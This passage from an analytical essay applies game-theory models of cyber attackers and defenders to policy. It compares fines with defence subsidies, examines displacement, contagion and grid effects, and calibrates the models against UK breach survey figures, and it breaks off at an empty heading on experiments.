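| Policy | Attack share | Defence share | Successful attacks | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 83% | 11% | 0.17 |
| Expected fine of 0.2 | 22% | 42% | 17% | 0.17 |
| Defence costs 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 11% | 83% | 6% | 0.33 |
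| Expected fine above 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

The fine of 0.2 increases successful attacks by half. Defenders are no worse off on average, because they save as much on defence as they lose to the extra breaches. As the fine approaches 0.4, successful attacks rise towards 22% of encounters. Above 0.4, attackers lose money even against undefended organisations, so attacks stop and nobody needs defence.

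The severe fine works only if the police can also catch people who attack undefended organisations. That may be unrealistic, since an organisation without monitoring might have no record of who broke in. Suppose the police catch attackers only when a defence stops them, so that f_s is zero. Attacking an undefended organisation then always earns 0.4, and no fine is large enough to end attacks. With f_u at 7.2, nine times the attacker's prize, only 8% of organisations have defence on average, the attack share is still 22%, and nearly all attacks succeed. This case is closest to the original inspection game, where only an inspector can catch an offender.

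The 2025 paper's formula for the mixed equilibrium has this property, since the fines appear in the defence share but not in the attack share. The paper's limits rule out cycles, so the paradox doesn't show up in its simulations.

The strong and weak game shows the same contrast if every defender loses 0.22 in a breach. An expected fine of 0.10 on attackers lowers the average share of strong defenders from 37% to 25% and leaves the attack share at 56%. Lowering the price of strong defence by 0.005, or about 1%, halves the attack share to 28%.

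Whether penalties or cheaper defence works better therefore depends on the payoff matrix, specifically on what an organisation with little or no protection earns when nobody attacks it, or loses when somebody does.

### What chance does to the paradox

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the paradox disappears in finite populations. They simulated 1,000 citizens, who could commit crimes, and 100 inspectors. Within each group, individuals copied more successful members until the whole group behaved alike. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and it died out least often when the penalty was moderate.

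With a very large penalty, the cycle passes close to zero crime, and chance can easily remove the last few criminals. With a light penalty, the cycle passes close to universal inspection. Chance then tends to remove the last inspectors who choose not to inspect, and crime is no longer worthwhile.

This only partly supports the case for penalties. In the simulations, crime that has died out can never return, even though a single new criminal could profit once inspectors had stopped inspecting. Real cybercrime differs because new criminals appear all the time.

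The result for large penalties also depends on the copying rule. Ishikawa and Fontanari divide every payoff difference by the largest possible difference in either group, so a huge penalty for criminals makes inspectors slow to change strategy. They say this slowness helps to end crime, but there is no obvious reason for real inspectors to react more slowly because criminals face longer sentences. In their equations for very large populations, a high penalty also raises the peaks of the crime cycle, so that nearly everyone commits crimes at times.

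When inspectors are extremely rare, the penalty no longer affects the outcome, even in a finite population. The outcome depends instead on whether crime starts above or below the level at which inspection is worthwhile. If it starts below, inspectors quickly stop inspecting, leaving no inspectors to copy, and crime takes over. Starting with little crime is therefore worse than starting with a lot. This result again assumes that nobody tries inspection after it has died out.

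The four-state chain lets new behaviours appear from time to time. For the cyclic example, with 100 players in each group and β = 1, all attackers are attacking 64% of the time. An expected fine of 0.2 lowers this to 36%, while halving the cost of defence lowers it only to 52%. The two policies rank in the opposite order in a very large population.

This happens because the fine makes attackers give up sooner when everyone is defended and return later when nobody is. But the chain is least reliable for games that cycle, so a modeller should check the reversal by solving the full process.

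### Adding people who neither offend nor punish

Some models of crime add a third strategy. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) places criminals, inspectors and ordinary people on a grid, where each player interacts only with four neighbours. Criminals do well among ordinary people, inspectors beat criminals, and ordinary people do better than inspectors because inspecting lowers a player's payoff. Over a wide range of payoffs, the three groups keep replacing one another, so crime keeps coming back.

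The population can respond abruptly to policy. In one example, the gain from a crime is 20% of the fine and an inspector's reward for catching a criminal is 50% of it. When the cost of inspection rises past about 56% of the fine, crime disappears and everyone becomes an inspector, because ordinary people disappear from the population before they can displace the inspectors. When the cost passes about 61%, criminals take over completely.

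Raising the fine reduces the cost of inspection, the gain from crime and the inspector's reward relative to the fine, so the effect depends on where the population starts. Perc and colleagues conclude that general statements such as "higher fines reduce crime" tend to be wrong. They point out that US robbery rates also rose and fell over several decades, but many other explanations fit that pattern.

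Rewarding inspectors more for punishing criminals can also backfire. Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, find that a larger reward helps inspectors only up to a point. Beyond it, ordinary people reappear and benefit from the inspectors' work without sharing the cost.

Punishers could also choose cheaper, milder punishment. In simulations with two milder kinds of punisher, criminals settled at about 46% of the population when the gain from crime was half the full fine, but at only 27% when it was 70% of the fine. In the first case, the mildest punishers drove out stricter ones who had been better at stopping criminals. In the second, both kinds survived and were effective against criminals together.

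These thresholds probably don't apply to cybersecurity, because the inspectors in both models earn a reward for catching criminals, while a firm that buys good security mainly protects itself. Still, given these models, it is risky to assume that a penalty effective between two groups will also work when bystanders can leave enforcement to others.

### Comparing policies at the same public cost

Png and Wang (2009), in *Information Security*, compare these policies using a model in which users and attackers respond to each other. They find that helping users protect themselves is more effective than enforcement when both precautions and attacks are cheap. Against targeted attacks, helping users works better for those who value security highly, while enforcement works better for those who value it less. The best policy may therefore differ between hospitals and restaurants.

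*Hackers, Users, Information Security* (Png, Tang and Wang, 2006) argues that cheaper protection leads users to fix more flaws, which makes them less attractive targets. A user who faces fewer attacks then has less reason to keep fixing flaws.

A fair comparison would give both policies the same budget. In the strong and weak baseline, paying 38 of the 100 defenders to use strong defence ends attacks and initially costs about 0.84 per round. To end attacks with penalties, a government needs an expected penalty above 0.30 for each of the 100 attackers.

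If the police catch 1% of attackers, the penalty has to be more than 30, or about 19 times what a criminal gains by breaching a weak defender. Policing would then match the cost of the subsidy if catching one attacker per round cost 0.84, about twice the price of strong defence for one organisation. If the harshest available penalty is 6, the police have to catch just over five attackers per round, and each catch would have to cost about 0.17 to match the subsidy. An international investigation probably costs far more than one firm's security tools, so the subsidy looks cheaper here. That conclusion depends on the cost of catching attackers, which the published models leave out.

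Models should also let the chance of catching an attacker vary with the target's defence. The 2025 model has separate probabilities for secured and unsecured systems, but its tests use the same expected fine for successful and unsuccessful attacks. Better monitoring might give the police the evidence they need, so subsidising it could also make penalties more effective.

The comparison should also be repeated with payoffs that produce cycles and with budgets too small to end attacks. If a breach costs every defender 0.22, keeping 38 strong defenders costs only about 0.38 per round, because strong defence is already the better choice under attack. But paying for only 19 would not reduce attacks on average if the other firms copied only one another, because fewer of them would buy strong defence and the overall share of strong defenders would return to an average of 37%. A subsidy for a few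 defenders can therefore fail for the same reason as a moderate fine, while a small price cut for everyone would still reduce attacks.

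## Accounting for effects between defenders

A firm that improves its security can lower or raise the risks that other firms face. It limits contagion, because an infection that never enters the firm cannot spread from there to its customers and suppliers. If enough firms improve their security, attacks may become unprofitable, and this deterrence helps other firms too. But attackers may instead move to firms with weaker protection, which harms those firms through displacement.

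Deterrence lowers x, the share of attackers who attack. Displacement changes how attacks are divided among defenders, and contagion adds attacks that reach a defender through other defenders. Bashir and colleagues include only deterrence in the strong and weak game, because its attackers meet defenders at random.

### When attackers can see who is weak

If attackers cannot tell strong defenders from weak ones, attacks in the baseline die out once the share of strong defenders exceeds the deterrence threshold of 37%. If attackers can tell, they pick weak targets and earn 0.300 per attack whatever the share of strong defenders, so attacks remain profitable until no weak targets are left.

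Suppose 100 attackers each make one attack per round on 100 defenders. If 40 defenders are strong and attackers avoid them, the 60 weak ones face 1.67 attacks each. Each attack reduces a weak defender's payoff by 0.1625 on average. The table gives long-run payoffs for a fixed share of strong defenders.

| Share with strong defence | Strong, attackers cannot tell | Weak, attackers cannot tell | Strong, attackers can tell | Weak, attackers can tell |
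|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.340 | 0.147 |
| 40% | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.340 | 0.079 |
| 60% | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.340 | −0.056 |

A policy can therefore help or harm weak defenders, depending on whether attackers can see who is weak. The earlier subsidy for 38 of 100 defenders raises the payoff of the other 62 from 0.188 to 0.350 if attackers cannot see this, but lowers it to 0.088 if they can.

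Displacement also gives firms much more reason to buy strong defence. When everyone is weak and under attack, the first firm to switch gains about 0.15, because attackers leave it alone. The other 99 together lose about 0.16, so defenders as a group are 0.01 worse off. This happens with every switch until the last weak firm switches. Attackers then have no profitable target, and once they stop, every defender earns 0.34.

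These figures assume that attackers who hit the same target each do the full damage and can each win the full prize. If a target's data could be stolen and sold only once, attackers would have to compete for it. Even then, about 16 attackers could attack one weak defender before their average profit fell to zero.

Attackers often have only partial information about their targets. If they can pick out a weak target in a share s of their attacks and choose at random in the rest, the deterrence threshold becomes 37%/(1 − s). It is 46% when s is 20% and 74% when s is 50%. When s is above 63%, attacks stay profitable as long as any weak defenders remain.

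Under constant attack, strong defence becomes worth buying once s passes about 13%, even if no other defender has it. When s is 20%, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which 46% of defenders are strong and 20% of attackers attack. Small cycles around this equilibrium grow, so the population does not settle there. As more firms adopt strong defence, targeted attacks concentrate on the remaining weak firms, which gives those firms more reason to adopt it too.

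Economists call choices that reinforce each other in this way strategic complements. In *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, Arce (2026) finds that the defences of competing digital ecosystems are complements when hackers choose their targets. In Arce's model, defence also makes an ecosystem more opaque.

Strong and weak firms have opposite interests in whether attackers can tell them apart. In the baseline under constant attack, a strong firm earns 0.340 if attackers recognise it and 0.165 if they don't, so it has good reason to advertise its security. But a certificate that keeps attackers away from one firm also helps them find firms without one.

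How much attackers can see probably depends on the type of attack. Mass phishing emails are sent almost at random. Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu point out in *Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style* that criminals explore systems before more deliberate attacks, using port scans, device fingerprinting and social engineering. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that the attacker can read the defender's whole architecture, which is a cautious assumption for anyone designing a defence.

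Attackers may prefer a stronger defender if the weakest one's data is worth little. In *The Adversarial Discount*, attackers choose the target with the highest value of breach probability times prize. With the baseline's attack costs, however, a strong defender's data would have to be worth about 6.4 to attract attackers away from a weak defender whose data is worth 1.60.

### Competing not to be the weakest

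Displacement is most extreme in the weakest-target game, where the attacker always breaches whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else alone. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents*, study a version in which players can buy protection or self-insurance. Protection may send the attacker elsewhere. Self-insurance, such as keeping good backups, reduces a player's own loss without affecting anyone else. A player's average cost is

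expected loss from an attack × uninsured share (only if nobody has less protection) + spending on protection + spending on insurance

No fixed set of choices is an equilibrium. If nobody has protection, any player can escape the attack by buying a tiny amount. If everyone has the same positive amount, they all suffer the attack anyway, so each would do better to stop paying. If the amounts differ, a better-protected player can save money by cutting back to just above the lowest amount.

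Equal players can reach an equilibrium by randomising their protection, but competition uses up everything they could gain from it. Each player's average cost equals the expected loss or the price of full insurance, whichever is lower. If ten firms each have an expected loss of 6 and insurance costs more than that, their costs total 60. Without competition, one firm would suffer the attack and the total would be about 6.

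When players are unequal, there may be no equilibrium even if they randomise. Suppose an attacker hits the less protected of two firms, causing an average loss of 8. Full protection would cost either firm 10, while full insurance costs the first firm 2 and the second 6. The first firm will buy protection rather than insurance only if the second is less protected more than 75% of the time. The second won't accept this, because it can always be the better protected firm by spending just over 2, which is more than the first would spend when it can insure for 2. But if the first firm stops buying protection, the second needs to spend only a tiny amount, and the first can then overtake it by spending slightly more.

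To minimise total costs, a planner would make one firm what Johnson and colleagues call a "sacrificial lamb". In this example, the first firm would buy insurance for 2 and accept the attack, while the second would spend just enough to be better protected than the first. A decoy system with nothing valuable on it might draw the attack without sacrificing a real firm.

In *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, Lou and Vorobeychik find similar waste among defenders who choose the probability of protecting each of their targets. An attacker sees these probabilities and attacks the target with the lowest one. If all the probabilities are equal and below 1, any defender can raise its own slightly and avoid the attack. When each defender has one target and protection costs no more than the target is worth, the only equilibrium is for every defender to protect its target all the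 time.

For example, suppose ten defenders each have a target worth 2 that costs 1 to protect. In equilibrium, they spend 10 in total. If none protected their targets, one would lose 2 and the others would lose nothing, so the equilibrium costs five times as much as the best outcome. In general, when the best outcome is to protect nothing, this ratio is the number of defenders times the cost of protection, divided by the value of a target.

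In a more general version, Lou and Vorobeychik find that the ratio usually approaches a constant as the number of defenders grows. The waste itself need not be smaller, because this version can give defenders a positive payoff when nobody attacks them, and the same waste is then smaller in proportion. If a year without an attack is worth 5 to each defender, the ratio approaches 5/4, but nearly every defender still spends 1 on protection that only shifts the attack to another defender.

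Both results assume that an attack will happen whatever defenders do, which makes protection look wasteful because it cannot reduce the number of attacks. In the strong and weak baseline, attacks end if everyone has strong defence, so a race that pushed every firm into buying it would almost double their payoffs, from 0.188 to 0.34. Whether firms spend too much or too little in such a race depends on whether attackers would eventually stop attacking.

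*The Adversarial Discount* makes the related argument that displacement leads each firm to overspend on its own defences, while firms share too little information about threats because most of the benefit goes to others. The argument rests on standard economic reasoning rather than a full equilibrium derived for many defenders, but it suggests subsidising shared threat detection before subsidising private tools.

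### Contagion and free riding

Contagion gives firms the opposite incentive. A firm that prevents infections also protects its neighbours but is not paid for this, so it tends to buy too little protection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* credits Kunreuther and Heal with identifying this effect in 2003.

A simple way to add contagion to the strong and weak baseline is to assume that each breached firm passes the attack on to one partner with weak defence. Switching the first firm from weak to strong defence lowers its breach probability from 25% to 18%, which saves the partner 0.07 × 0.1625 = 0.011 on average. The switch costs the first firm 0.022 under constant attack. A firm with two such partners would save them slightly more than it lost by switching, but it would still have no reason of its own to switch.

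The benefit is larger if the attack gets past the partner's defence automatically, as it can when criminals tamper with a supplier's software updates. A weakly defended customer then loses the full 0.65 each time the supplier is breached, so the supplier's switch saves each customer about 0.046. One customer would be enough to justify the switch. This is a good reason to subsidise software suppliers before ordinary firms with few connections.

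In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) shows that the quality of protection can determine whether others also protect themselves. In the paper's epidemic model, an unprotected computer may become infected directly and then infect its neighbours. Lelarge calls protection strong if it blocks infection completely and weak if it only makes infection less likely. The baseline's strong defence would be weak by this definition because it still lets some attacks through.

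In Lelarge's numerical example, computers have an average of ten connections. An unprotected computer has a 1% chance of direct infection, and an infected computer has a 50% chance of infecting each unprotected neighbour. Partial protection lowers that chance to 10%. The table, calculated from Lelarge's equations, shows by how many percentage points buying protection reduces a computer's chance of infection.

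| Share already protected | Complete protection | Partial protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 36 |
| 50% | 89 | 45 |
| 80% | 14 | 53 |
| 90% | 2 | 53 |

Complete protection becomes less valuable as others buy it, because fewer infections are left to avoid. Partial protection at first becomes more valuable as others buy protection. When nobody else is protected, a computer is exposed to the infection so many times that it has a 63% chance of catching it even with partial protection. As others protect themselves, it has fewer infected neighbours and its protection is more likely to work. Once nearly everyone is protected, the value of partial protection also falls.

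Complete and partial protection spread very differently. Suppose protection costs 40% of what an infection would cost, and every computer's owner has the same amount to lose. About 75% of owners buy complete protection, however many had it at the start, and 10% of computers still become infected. At the same price, nobody buys partial protection if fewer than about 25% of owners already have it. Above that level, adoption rises to about 97%. A temporary subsidy could therefore have a lasting effect on the adoption of partial protection, as in the earlier tipping models, but not of complete protection.

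Even 75% protection is too low for society as a whole. In this example, a planner would protect about 82% of computers, which lowers the average cost of protection and infections from 40% to 34% of the potential loss. Lelarge proves that owners in this kind of model always invest less than a planner would. The proof relies on attacks being random, and Lelarge leaves strategic attackers to future work.

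Which firms free ride can matter more than how many do. La finds that a widespread infection can become more likely as firms become more connected, even though more of them buy protection. La suspects that some fairly well-connected firms stop buying protection because they can rely on others, and an infection that reaches one of these firms has many ways to spread.

### When displacement and contagion occur together

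Many real attacks involve both effects. A criminal may look for the weakest firm and then use its email accounts to attack its customers. Huang and colleagues represent both effects as links between players. A link is positive if one firm's effort makes another more secure, and negative if it makes the other less secure.

Positive links between firms lead to free riding. Suppose a firm wants a total security level of 10, its neighbour spends 4, and the link between them has a strength of +0.5. The neighbour's spending counts as 2 units of the firm's security, so the firm buys only 8. Negative links lead to a security race. If the strength is −0.5 because the neighbour's defences send attackers to the firm, the firm has to buy 12.

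Huang and colleagues also compare defenders who commit to their spending before the attacker acts and those who choose it at the same time. When the attacker has a large influence, committing first can reduce both free riding and spending. But firms that relied heavily on others may lose some of that support and have to spend more themselves. The attacker may then increase its effort.

Whether defenders as a group invest too much or too little depends on which effect is stronger. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) studies organisations that hold one another's sensitive information. The organisations always invest too little against random attacks. Against an attacker who chooses targets, they invest too much if they seldom share information and too little if they share it often.

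Other networks can give different results. In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) find that a strategic attacker gives defenders an added incentive to overinvest, because each can push the attack elsewhere. Their proof that defenders underinvest under random attacks requires the cost of extra protection to rise steeply enough and the network to have a suitable shape. According to *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015), the 2013 model allows both overinvestment and underinvestment under either kind of attack.

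A government therefore needs to know how attacks spread before it decides what to subsidise. Subsidies for protection are likely to help if a sector's main problem is infections that pass between connected firms. If criminals mostly choose whichever unconnected firms are easiest to attack, subsidising some firms may mainly divert criminals to the others.

### Attackers and defenders on a grid

In their July 2026 model, Bashir and colleagues examine what happens when players deal only with their neighbours. Each player both attacks and defends, or does only one of these, or neither. In every encounter, one player takes the attacking role while the other defends, and then they swap. A player's payoff is the average of the two roles:

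½ × (result of its attacking choice against the other's defence + result of its own defence against the other's attacking choice)

Bashir and colleagues justify the double role by citing national cyber agencies, which both attack and defend, and firms whose red teams carry out test attacks. But a red team attacks its own employer's systems with permission, so the model seems to fit rival states much better than clinics or accountants.

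The players occupy a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, so each has four neighbours. At each step, a random player adds up its payoffs from its four encounters, compares the total with one neighbour's, and may copy that neighbour's strategy under the Fermi rule, with β = 0.1. A simulation lasts 30,000 rounds of 10,000 steps. Bashir and colleagues average the last 5,000 rounds and repeat each simulation ten times.

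Bashir and colleagues then vary the cost of attacking and the effectiveness of defence, and compare the grid with a mixed population of 100 players in which anyone can meet anyone. In the mixed population, several behaviours coexist over a wide range of values. On the grid, the boundaries between outcomes are sharp, and peaceful players who defend themselves dominate over a much larger range than in the mixed population. They attribute this to network reciprocity, in which neighbouring defenders form clusters, earn more than the attackers around them and gradually expand.

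### What the payoff matrix does to the grid

The printed payoff matrix bases a player's defensive payoff on its opponent's defence instead of its own. Defence then benefits the defender's neighbours instead of the defender. With the values used to compare the grid and the mixed population (b_d = 1 and c_d = 0.4), a peaceful player under this matrix earns 0.3 more from meeting a peaceful defender than from meeting a peaceful non-defender, whether or not the first player defends itself.

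This could produce the clusters. On a grid, players copy their neighbours, so defenders tend to be next to other defenders and receive more of these gifts, which raises their payoffs and spreads their behaviour. In a mixed population, defenders and non-defenders receive almost the same number of gifts, so defence has no advantage and the share of defenders drifts by chance. The cost of defence also falls on the neighbours, which fits the small effect of this cost in the published results.

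One can check this in the mixed population without running a simulation. Suppose attacking costs 0.8 and defence stops 80% of attacks, with the other values as in the comparison. With the printed matrix, the population spends a little under half its time in the state where everyone is peaceful and defended, and the rest is spread over the other three states. With the formula, it spends about 90% of its time in that state. The printed matrix would give the broad coexistence that Bashir and colleagues report, so correcting it might remove much of the difference between the mixed population and the grid.

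The comparison has two other problems. The grid has 10,000 players and the mixed population only 100, so chance matters far more in the mixed population. Players on the grid also compare total payoffs from four encounters, while those in the mixed population compare average payoffs. This has much the same effect as making β four times as large on the grid. Both differences would make the grid's boundaries sharper even if its structure had no effect, so a fair test would use the same number of players and average payoffs in both populations.

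Some of the examples cannot show that defence deters attackers. In one, an attack costs 0.8 and earns a prize of 0.8 if it succeeds, so attackers only break even against undefended targets. In another, the prize is 0.7, so they lose 0.1, and attacks would disappear even without any defence. Both examples break the model's rule that the prize must exceed the cost of attacking, and both set b_d at 1.2, above its limit of 1.

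The pictures of spreading clusters are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that attacks decline as they become less profitable. In one series, a successful attack earns 0.7, defence stops half of all attacks, and the cost of attacking rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.7. Before averaging the roles, the profit from attacking a defended player is 0.15, −0.05 and −0.35 respectively. Bashir and colleagues report that attacks persist at the lowest cost, decline as the cost rises and almost disappear at the highest, which the profits alone would predict.

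Network reciprocity could still matter with the correct payoffs, but the helpful behaviour would be not attacking. If an attack costs 0.4, earns 1 when it succeeds and fails half the time, a player who doesn't attack a defended neighbour gives up only 0.05 per encounter. The neighbour gains 0.5 if w and b_d are both 1. Peaceful groups could therefore do better than groups of attackers, even where attacking is slightly profitable. Rerunning the grid with the corrected matrix would show whether this advantage is large enough for peaceful groups to spread.

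Location could also matter in the strong and weak game, where attackers and defenders are separate groups. If 20% of defenders are strong and spread evenly across all sectors, a random attack earns 0.138. Suppose instead that the strong defenders all belong to one sector containing 40% of defenders, and that each criminal specialises in a single sector. Half the defenders in that sector are then strong, so a random attack on it loses 0.104 and attacks there die out. The strong 20% would protect 40% of all defenders, although criminals who could easily switch sectors would move to the other 60%.

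## Setting the parameters and testing the predictions

The payoffs in the strong and weak game have no units, and Bashir and colleagues did not compare the model's results with real data. Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the forecast, so anyone who wants to use the model to advise a real sector needs to estimate its parameters first, and then look for predictions that data could prove wrong.

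| Quantity | What could measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, p | Insurance claims by security control, tests in which hired teams attack defended systems | Careful firms buy more controls and also avoid breaches in other ways |
| Breach loss, w | Studies of incident costs by firm size | A few huge losses dominate the average |
| Cost of defending, c_d | Prices of tools and certificates, staff time | Few firms record the staff time |
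| Benefit of defending, b_d | Earnings of similar firms with and without the defence in a year without attacks | Better-run firms may earn more anyway |
| Cost of attacking, c_a | Prices of stolen passwords and hacking tools, hours that test teams spend | Nobody knows how criminals value their time or the risk of arrest |
| Benefit of attacking, b_a | Ransom payments, prices of stolen data | Victims often keep payments secret |
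| Share of attackers who attack, x | Changes in the number of attacks over time | Nobody can count the criminals who stay away |
| Share with strong defence, y | Surveys of controls, numbers of certificates | The answer depends on which controls count as strong |
| Selection intensity, β | Experiments, responses to price changes | The value depends on the units of the payoffs |
| Committed defenders, z | Lists of regulated organisations | A legal duty does not guarantee strong defence |

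Effectiveness also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a firm receives a phishing email every week and suffers a serious breach once in 50 years on average. Its defence then stops 99.96% of the emails, and the firm avoids a serious breach in 98% of years. If a breach earns the criminal £10,000, the emails are profitable only if each costs less than about £4. A modeller therefore has to measure p, c_a and b_a for the same unit, whether that is an email or a year of attempts.

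### What the official figures count

The UK government surveys businesses about cyber security every year. According to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, the survey uses random sampling and includes the smallest firms, so it should represent businesses better than a list of publicly reported incidents. A summary of the latest results, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, gives these figures for the previous 12 months.

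| Size of business | Reported a breach or attack |
|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 42% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 46% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 65% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% |
| All businesses | 43% |

These percentages combine breaches with attempts that did no harm, and phishing alone affected 38% of businesses. They don't measure the share of attackers who attack or the share of attacks that succeed.

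Large firms have more employees for criminals to email and more specialists to notice an attack, so a higher reported breach rate would not necessarily mean they are easier to breach. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) reports that the overall rate fell from 50% in 2024 to about 43%, mainly because fewer micro and small businesses identified phishing. Criminals may have sent fewer emails, filters may have caught more of them, or staff may have failed to recognise them.

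The rates also depend on the survey used. *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* cites a separate government survey in which 82% of medium and large businesses had an incident in the past year, well above the 65% and 69% in the table.

Estimates of how many firms have strong defence vary just as much. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 41% of small businesses had carried out a cyber security risk assessment and 52% had a formal policy. If a risk assessment counted as strong defence, small firms would already be above the baseline's 37% deterrence threshold, yet attacks continue. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, gives a much lower figure. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, or about one for every 93 of the roughly 5.7 million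 small and medium-sized businesses.

### A rough calibration for a small firm

A simple place to start is a small UK firm deciding whether to pay for better protection. Its expected saving each year is

chance of a serious breach × share of breaches prevented × loss per breach

The estimated chance of a serious breach depends on how many businesses are counted. *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* puts the average cost of a significant attack at almost £195,000 and the total cost to UK businesses at £14.7 billion a year. If significant attacks account for the entire total, there are about 75,000 of them a year. The 2025 survey's figures imply that it covers about 1.4 million businesses, so about 5% would suffer such an attack each year. With 5.7 million businesses, the estimate falls to 1.3%.

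The other estimate comes from the latest survey, in which 5% of businesses with a breach or attack lost revenue or share value, up from 2% a year earlier. That is about 2% of all businesses, up from about 1%. A range of 1% to 5% covers all these estimates.

The share of breaches that better protection prevents is less certain. In the published baseline, strong defence cuts the breach probability from 25% to 18%, a 28% reduction. At the high end, a *ministerial letter on cyber security to small businesses* (2025) states that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Firms that seek certification are probably more careful already, so the certificate's own effect is likely to be smaller.

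The £195,000 loss is an average for businesses in general. The table assumes that a small firm could lose as little as a tenth of that. The values in the middle column are guesses, rounded.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious breach in a year | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of breaches prevented | 28% | 50% | 92% |
| Loss per breach | £19,500 | £60,000 | £195,000 |
| Expected saving per year | £55 | £600 | £8,970 |

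The highest saving is more than 160 times the lowest. Certification normally costs a small or medium-sized firm about £320 to £500 before tax, but the firm may also need staff time, advice or new computers. If the full first-year cost is between £320 and £5,000, the evidence is too imprecise to show whether protection is worthwhile for a typical small firm. Better measurements of the size of the loss would help most, because it contributes a factor of ten to the uncertainty, compared with five for the chance of a breach and about three for the share prevented.

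The same figures can convert the published baseline into pounds. A weak defender has a 25% chance of a breach each time it is attacked, so one encounter corresponds to 5 to 25 years. Strong defence costs 0.21 more per encounter, about a third of the 0.65 that a weak defender loses in a breach. If that loss is £195,000, strong defence costs about £2,500 to £12,600 more per year, and if the loss is a tenth as large, about £250 to £1,260 more. Both ranges are believable prices for a better security service.

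The baseline's effectiveness figures are harder to justify. If strong defence prevented 92% of the breaches that occur with weak defence, it would stop 98% of attacks, not the baseline's 82%. With a total breach loss of 0.97 for every defender, the extra effectiveness under constant attack would then be worth 0.22, slightly more than its extra cost, compared with only 0.07 at 82%.

If defences were more effective, deterrence would also depend less on the unexplained difference in attack costs. Even if an attack cost 0.10 and the prize were 1.60 for both kinds of target, attackers would lose money on defenders that stopped 98% of attacks, and the deterrence threshold would be about 82%. An insurer could narrow this range by comparing the same firms' claims before and after they improved their security.

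The calibration also raises a doubt about whether firms can learn which defence works better by watching each other. If 2% of firms have a serious breach each year, a group of 100 has about two, which is far too few for a comparison. Firms that copy each other are therefore probably responding more to reputation, advice or price than to observed losses.

### Comparing the model with past attacks

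In 2025, Bashir and colleagues compared their basic model with a public dataset of attacks reported from 2014 to 2020, citing a 2022 study by Elinor Tsen, Ryan Ko and Sergeja Slapničar. They noted that small organisations faced more attacks than large ones, that organisations with low to medium use of digital technology faced more than highly digital ones, and that organisations with better prevention, detection and recovery suffered fewer successful attacks. They concluded that the model is consistent with real attacks.

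Matching the direction of three trends is a weak test. A model that guessed each direction by tossing a coin would get all three right one time in eight. The patterns also have simpler explanations:

- There are far more small firms than large ones, so small firms can suffer more attacks in total even if each is less likely to be attacked. The official survey's rates run the other way, although better detection in large firms may explain part of that.
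- Highly digital organisations may be rarer in the data, or may belong to sectors that interest criminals less.
- Better prevention should reduce successful attacks in any sensible model, including one in which nobody copies anyone and attackers never react.

The first two patterns are not really predictions of the model either. Its attackers choose targets at random, so it cannot explain why small organisations would face more attacks than large ones. Bashir and colleagues found that a higher cost of defence makes universal attack and defence stable in fewer random games. That result compares different games, so it does not show how attacks divide among organisations within one game.

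Timing would be a better test, because the models' predictions differ most in how behaviour changes over time. In the cyclic game, defence keeps rising after attacks start to fall, and declines only once attacks are below their average. In the published game, defence rises until everyone has adopted it and then stays there.

The UK figures seem to fit the cycle, but they could also reflect chance. In 2025 fewer small businesses identified phishing, and in 2025/26 fewer had risk assessments (down from 48% to 41%), formal policies (59% to 52%) and continuity plans that covered cyber security (53% to 44%). All these measures returned to their 2023/24 levels, so the previous year may have been unusually good, or the sample unusual. Over the same period, the share of micro businesses with an outside security provider rose from 39% to 44%. Distinguishing a cycle from chance would take many years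 of data, preferably following the same firms and recording attacks separately from how well firms detect them.

### What thousands of random games can show

Bashir and colleagues used 100,000 random games in 2025 and 10,000 in their May 2026 paper. Such tests show whether a result depends on one favourable choice of parameter values. If subsidies increase strong defence in nearly all the games, the result is robust within the parameter ranges and assumptions behind those games.

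Running more games reduces the sampling error but does not make the assumptions more realistic. In all 10,000 games, a strong defender lost more from a breach than a weak one did, so none could show the cycles that appear when both lose the same amount. The average rate of successful attacks without committed defenders was 0.134, with a sampling error of only about 0.001. That error measures how precisely the average was calculated over the chosen parameter ranges, not how close it is to the real rate.

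The ranges chosen for a model's parameters can decide its result, even when nothing about the real world has changed. Suppose nobody attacks, and the costs and benefits of both grades of defence are random numbers between 0 and 1, with strong defence having the larger cost and the larger benefit. Strong defence then has the higher payoff in exactly half the games, because its extra cost and extra benefit follow the same distribution. If costs range only from 0 to 0.5, it has the higher payoff in 71% of games.

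Random sampling is more informative when the ranges come from evidence. If we draw the three quantities from the ranges in the calibration table and the cost of protection from £320 to £5,000, sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale, protection is worth its cost in about 30% of draws. Cutting the cost by £240, roughly what the smallest firms save with a 75% discount on the certificate, raises this share to about 40%.

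These percentages still depend on guesses, especially about costs and small firms' losses, and are not forecasts of adoption. Actual certification is much lower, at about 4% even among only the 1.4 million businesses that the 2025 survey represents. Many firms may have the protections without the certificate. Others may face costs that the calculation leaves out, or may never have considered certification.

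### Experiments with attackers and defenders

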